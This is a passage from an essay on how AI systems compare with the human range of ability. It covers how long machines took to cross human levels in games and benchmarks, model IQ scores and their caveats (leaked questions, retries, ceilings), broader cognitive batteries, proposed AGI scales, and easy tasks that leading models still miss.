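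On these dates, models went from the level of the average person to that of the specialist in 29 months. The lab forecast that they would reach the level of top performers, such as a three-time olympiad gold medallist, after another 29 months, in October 2027. The pace is even partly because the method fits a straight line to the scores of the best models.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up by the same lab, splits the single scale into separate skills and finds different crossing dates for each. By August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though those tests reward a breadth of recall that no person has. In abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person, although four of the ten runs of the analysis still put them below average. The lab expected them to reach the experts in spring 2027.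 Depending on the skill and the analysis, language models may have passed the average person in December 2022 or the summer of 2026, or may not have done so by then.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the source of the comparison with 13- and 14-year-olds, also reports skills separately. It shows steady progress on every observable dimension and almost no sign that the pace changed.

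In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed the recorded cases and estimated that machines took one to two years to go from well below expert level on an individual test to matching or exceeding it. On a set of graduate-level science questions built in late 2023, PhD-level experts got 65% right and the best model at the time got 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. In olympiad mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold.

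The jump is even sharper in detective-style reasoning. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) places GPT-4.1 at the average human level and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months later, in the top 5%. But GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, is a reasoning model, so the gap partly reflects a change of method.

These crossings are much faster than the ones in chess and Go, but they cover less of the human range, since they run from "well below expert" to expert rather than from beginner to champion. Some of the human levels are also questionable. On a set of difficult published medical cases, 21 physicians averaged 20% while a Microsoft system scored at least 80%, but the physicians were generalists who couldn't search the internet or consult colleagues. Margondai and colleagues point out that many of the most striking results come from the companies that made the systems.

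The choice of measure can affect both a model's rank and how fast models seem to improve. In programming contests, *ALE-Bench* (2025) found that one OpenAI model was in the top 11.8% of contestants by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed machine-learning experiments, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The study measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. Experts could match GPT-4, from 2023, with about 3% of the computing it used, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Yet the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', doubled about every 15 months throughout.

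Machines are still crossing the human range in some skills. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals was better. In August 2026 the best model's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, Yudkowsky admitted that he had misjudged the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, in reply to a user of the social network X who had called the chart completely wrong. He blamed the mistake partly on "youthful idealism". But he added that this stretch had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

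The share of a task's history that machines have spent inside the human range varies widely. Chess programs were inside it for 49 of the 63 years from 1957 to 2020, while image classifiers were between the levels of untrained and trained people for only 3 of the 22 years from 1998 to 2020.

A small share of the years can contain a large share of the work. If the effort going into AI doubled every five years, the latest five years would contain about half of all the effort to date. The 7% is therefore a fair description of how much of the time the crossing took, but weak evidence that the human range is narrow when measured by the effort needed to cross it.

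In the forum debate that followed, participants also disagreed about what the original claim had been. Some saw nothing to concede, because they had always taken the drawing to be about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's. Others remembered a claim that AI would go from nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. They could point to Yudkowsky's old debate with Robin Hanson, in which a "fast" rise meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Yudkowsky then confirmed that the concession was about the time between the two levels, not about how far intelligence could extend beyond them.

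Several participants thought that even the claim about speed hadn't been tested. Some said it concerned a more complete mind than today's language models, which they doubted had reached the village idiot's level in every respect that matters. Another said that a crossing interrupted by a ten-year slump would still look almost vertical on a long enough chart. That defense removes most of the claim's value as a forecast, since people who want to know what comes after an average mind care whether it will come in a week or a decade.

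The drawing has no time axis, so no crossing time can refute it. Bostrom does mention time in his version, and puts only moments between the two levels. If language models count as having reached the lower level by 2024, the gap has already lasted years.

### An average result as a stage

An average result can easily be a passing stage, as it was in chess. At the constant pace assumed earlier, chess programs would have been within 200 points of the average player for about nine years, long enough for someone to see a whole series of average programs and conclude that chess programs typically play at that level. The best language models took only 14 months to get from the level of the average person to that of the educated outsider on the policy lab's scale.

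A system usually stays at the level it had when its makers finished it. People may keep using it for years because it is cheap or familiar, so the typical system in use can still be at the average human level long after the best systems have passed that level.

An engineered mind would stay at the human average only if progress stopped there, and none of the five AI Impacts cases shows that happening. Draughts did reach a limit in 2007, when researchers worked out how both sides can always force a draw, but that was 13 years after Chinook had drawn level with Tinsley. In chess, the best program of 2020 had a rating of 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest any person has achieved. The closest thing to a stall inside the human range is Alexander's impression of self-driving cars in 2017, and even those were already better than the worst drivers.

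## Where current AI systems score against people

By late 2026 the best AI systems were scoring far above the human average on IQ puzzles, and AI had solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. The same systems still gave wrong answers to some questions that most people would find trivial.

### IQ puzzles

The most quoted scores come from Tracking AI, a website where Maxim Lott gives chatbots two IQ tests. One is a 35-puzzle test that Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, has published online. Lott wrote the other and keeps it offline so its questions can't get into a model's training data, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains. On both tests, 100 is the human average.

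The scores below come from press reports. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives both scores for o3, Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* gives both for Grok-4, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives the highest public score. The latest score comes from *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site ETtoday.

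| Model | Questions | IQ | People who score that high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, April 2025 | Public | 136 | 1 in 122 |
| o3, April 2025 | Unpublished | 116 | 1 in 7 |
| Grok-4, late 2025 | Public | 136 | 1 in 122 |
| Grok-4, late 2025 | Unpublished | 126 | 1 in 24 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026 | Public | 150 | 1 in 2,300 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Unpublished | 136 | 1 in 122 |

GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on the unpublished questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was next with exactly 130, and the models behind it scored between about 117 and 123.

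The best models now score above average on this kind of puzzle. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) notes that earlier systems scored well below average on both of Lott's tests. The top score on unpublished questions rose by 20 points in the 15 months from o3 to GPT-5.6. At that pace, the top score would take a little under two years to rise from 85 to 115.

Unlike a person's score, though, a model's is evidence about puzzles and not yet about general capability.

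Scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities look like IQs, but the index ranks models against each other across many benchmarks, and 100 on it does not represent the average person. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which does not mean that the model matches the roughly 1 person in 185,000 with an IQ that high. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) covers a site that does estimate IQs for models. In May 2026, the site put GPT-5.5 at about 136, with its closest rivals four or five points behind.

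### Leaks, retries and ceilings

A model's training data may include the Mensa Norway puzzles and their answers. If the model can work out 25 of the 35 puzzles and has memorized the answers to half of the rest, it will get about 30 right, but the extra five won't reflect its reasoning. Memorization seems to explain the 20-point gap between o3's two scores, though CryptoSlate also describes the unpublished test as harder, which could account for some of the difference. Grok-4's gap was 10 points.

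Even when a test's questions are secret, developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who tune their models for leaderboards to students cramming for an exam. People can practice for IQ tests too, but most of those whose scores set the norms presumably practiced far less.

A model can take the same test many times, so it matters which score is reported. If its score varied between attempts as much as a person's does on a test with a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points. The best of seven attempts would then be about 9 points too high on average, while the mean of the seven would have no such bias and a standard error of 2.5 points. Tracking AI reports an average of recent attempts, which reduces the effect of luck. Averaging doesn't correct for leaked answers, because a model that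 has memorized an answer will give it every time.

The test's ceiling makes high scores less reliable. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles right, which put it above about nine people in ten, at an IQ of about 119. Only ten puzzles separate that level from a perfect score, so a couple of lucky guesses can greatly raise a model's estimated rank. A score of 150 is therefore decent evidence that a model is well above average at these puzzles, but poor evidence that it ranks at 1 in 2,300 people rather than 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

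An AI system's score also depends on how it is set up. In a study described by PsyPost, a chatbot's score varied with which of three modes it ran in, and changed again when the researchers had a second AI criticize its answers and a third suggest revisions. The setup had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher figure seems fairer to compare with human scores, because human players can also remember their reasoning as they play.

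### Scores on broader batteries

Psychologists who want a careful IQ score use a battery of different tests rather than the shortcut of a single kind of puzzle. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted eleven parts of the Wechsler adult scale and gave them to six models, most of them from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers by the usual rules. The researchers left out the parts that require a person to draw or handle objects, so there was no score for processing speed.

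The models did extremely well with words and symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension, and several models reached 150 on working memory, the highest score available. On perceptual reasoning, which uses picture puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best of the six with 81, around the 10th percentile. The other five were below the 1st percentile, which means an IQ under about 65.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning. If the two abilities count equally and correlate at 0.5 among people, these scores combine to give an IQ of 115, which is that of a fairly bright person. This combined score understates the model's verbal comprehension and overstates its perceptual reasoning.

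These results are old for this field. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* lists the picture-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro as tied for first place on Tracking AI with a score of 145. The picture-reading version of GPT-4o had scored 63 in 2025. Abstract picture puzzles have quickly gone from a weakness of AI systems to a strength.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had also noticed that the Wechsler scale, whose digit-span questions stop at nine digits, was nearing the limit of what it could measure. They wrote a harder battery of 428 questions, with sequences of up to 1,600 items, and gave it to six Gemini models from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The newest model's odds of a right answer were more than 50 times the oldest model's. On a question that the oldest model had an even chance of getting right, the newest would be right about 98% of the time.

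The gains were uneven. Two tests used the same algebra, one in words and the other in pictures of balanced scales, and the models improved much faster on the one in words. They improved slowly at spotting what was missing from a picture. The new battery's norms come from other models, so its scores can show which abilities are improving but not how a model compares with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tries to cover the whole range of mental abilities by scoring AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score. The ten come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely tested model of how human abilities are organized.

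| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of a checklist that it completed. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 beats 57% of people or has 57% of a person's intelligence. Since no ability can earn more than 10%, a system gets full marks in mathematics for matching an educated adult and no more for surpassing every mathematician. A system that scored 100% could therefore have the ability of an ordinary graduate or of a genius.

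The scores show that GPT-5 was far from an average mind in the sense that matters for a copied person. An average adult can remember next week what happened today, but GPT-5 scored zero for that ability and full marks in mathematics.

The weights are again a matter of choice. GPT-5 would score 63% if long-term storage didn't count, and 97% if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics did. If its weakest ability decided the result, it would score 0%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism. The list of abilities is protected from tampering because it comes from a theory that AI researchers didn't write, but they still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what sort of memory a system may use and how to combine the results. The memory rule could greatly affect the score of a system that keeps notes in a file.

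There are no comparable scores for newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses their published figures. The zero for long-term storage therefore describes AI systems as of 2025.

### Percentiles among educated adults

A more direct way to place a system in the human range is to give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions and count how many people the machine beats. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition.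 The tasks would be secret, and an outside party would check them and the results.

The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. That sample's median is presumably above the median for all adults, so a system at the sample's 50th percentile would score somewhat above the average adult.

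Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile: a system below the human median in at least one faculty, a system above the median in all ten, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. They don't combine the ten percentiles into one number. Few people would fit even the second profile. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median in all ten, and about 1 in 100,000 would be at the 99th percentile or higher in all ten.

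Most people, then, are below the median in at least one mental ability, and so is the typical person in the argument from rarity. A system above the median in every ability would already fit the forecast poorly.

The proposal is still a plan. The paper profiles three invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They would also test a whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that the same model would then become more intelligent when someone wrote better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

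### A scale based on how few people succeed

Most AI benchmarks have no human scores at all, or scores from whichever students and colleagues were available. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to put all such tests on scales that refer to the whole population of the world. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would get it right and B is a fixed number, the base. Each step up the scale divides the number of people who succeed by B. With a base of 10, the levels look like this.

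| Level | People who would succeed | IQ that is equally rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 in 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 119 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 135 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 146 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 156 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 164 |

A system that can answer questions up to level 3, and no further, does what one person in a thousand can do. Each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge would have its own scale. The scale separates people in the upper tail well but puts everyone below average in the first 0.3 of a level, so it would be poor at distinguishing an average mind from a weak one.

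Romero and colleagues call it a ratio scale, but like IQ it measures rarity and not amounts of ability.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate p. They used questions with known success rates from school surveys, reasoning tests and the UK Biobank test. In one question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it got it right. The researchers gave the models the question, that figure and a description of the students, then asked what share of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

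A second language model step had already rated how much each question demands of each ability, on levels from 0 to 5. A scale's base is the factor by which the number of people who succeed falls with each higher level. The best estimates were about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for the length of a task, rather than 10 for every scale. About 1 person in 130 would therefore succeed at a level-3 question if the difficulty was knowledge, and about 1 in 33,000 if it was length. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions rated as much harder were hardly any harder for people.

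Romero and colleagues report that once the scales are made comparable, current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in its other abilities. This agrees with GPT-5's score of 9% out of a possible 10% for general knowledge. If they are right, any fact-heavy exam will make a system look more exceptional than it is. But their main results are about calibrating the scales and don't include scores for particular AI systems, so the size of the difference isn't clear.

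The estimates of p are also shaky. To check them, the researchers gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked them to predict the rate for all test-takers. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the actual rates. On TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted rates gave about 0.83, so the language models made the ranking of TIMSS questions worse.

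Even a perfect result on this check would show only that a model can extrapolate from some test-takers to all test-takers. Extrapolating to all of humanity, including babies and people with dementia, is a much bigger step. Romero and colleagues note that including these groups makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach than it would be against healthy, educated adults. For now, the method shows how a proper placement could work, but I would put little weight on any particular level it assigns.

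### Results beyond the best people

Some achievements can be judged without a norm group. Howlett reports in *AI gets a C on its hardest math test yet* that language models were still judged useful but deeply flawed research assistants after a mid-2026 test organized by leading mathematicians. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society, an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* adds the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite a computer-checked version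 of the generalized hypothesis in *Humanity’s First Exam*.

An average adult would have no realistic chance of proving any of these, even with unlimited time, and the best mathematicians had not managed it either. The forecast "probably about average" is wrong for the leading systems in mathematics. Neither luck nor leaked questions can explain the results, since there were no existing answers to leak.

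These successes are still a selective record. Developers can try their systems on many open problems and announce only the ones they solve, so a list of proofs shows what AI can do at its best but not how often it fails. The proofs also come from several systems, while the forecast is about a single mind. AGI Society notes of Navier–Stokes that GPT-6 Astra may not be able to do what OpenAI's internal model can.

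A fixed set of questions avoids the first problem. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to AGI Society. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 57.2% with tools. High marks on set problems don't show that Astra would choose better problems than a mathematician.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design comes closer to that kind of judgment, and Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently on it than the best expert. ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In April 2025, typical people scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version, and o3 scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

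Human percentiles can't show how far above people a system is. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* discusses one alternative, in which the AI writes the exam. A system would count as superintelligent if it could write questions that human experts couldn't answer even with their usual tools, but whose answers they could easily check and understand afterwards. Such a test could establish that a system was beyond the human range only in subjects where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

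### Where ordinary people still do better

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions that are meant to be easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each made up of one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

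The five best models got 96 to 98% of individual questions right. Kelly and colleagues focused more on how often a model gets every question in a family right. By that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. About 73% of wrong answers were to visual questions, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. In earlier tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, models had also persistently struggled to spot what was missing from a picture.

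Independent errors would explain most of the drop from 97% to 86%, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time would get all four questions in a family right only 89% of the time. A person who gets one question in a hundred wrong would fail about 4% of the families. The questions are also a biased sample of easy tasks, because the researchers chose them partly for how surprising it would be to see a leading model fail. The exam is good evidence that the best models still misread simple pictures a few times in a hundred, but it doesn't show that they are below average at everyday thinking in general.

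The weakest model in the main comparison, one of the cheaper ones, got all four questions right in only 18.6% of families. Since many people use a cheap model instead of the best one, the typical AI system in use may be much less reliable at simple tasks than the top-scoring models.

People have almost lost their lead over AI on text questions. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday problems about space, time and social situations, written so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7% and a version of Claude Fable scored 81.9%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out the claim on its website that people beat every model tested.

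Experienced researchers also keep their advantage at judging research proposals, but most adults couldn't do that either.

Simple tasks that defeat the leading models may be getting harder to find. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for new ones. These tasks matter a good deal for the forecast, because without them no choice of weights could bring a system's overall score down to average. Few may be left once models stop misreading pictures and learn to store new memories as people do.
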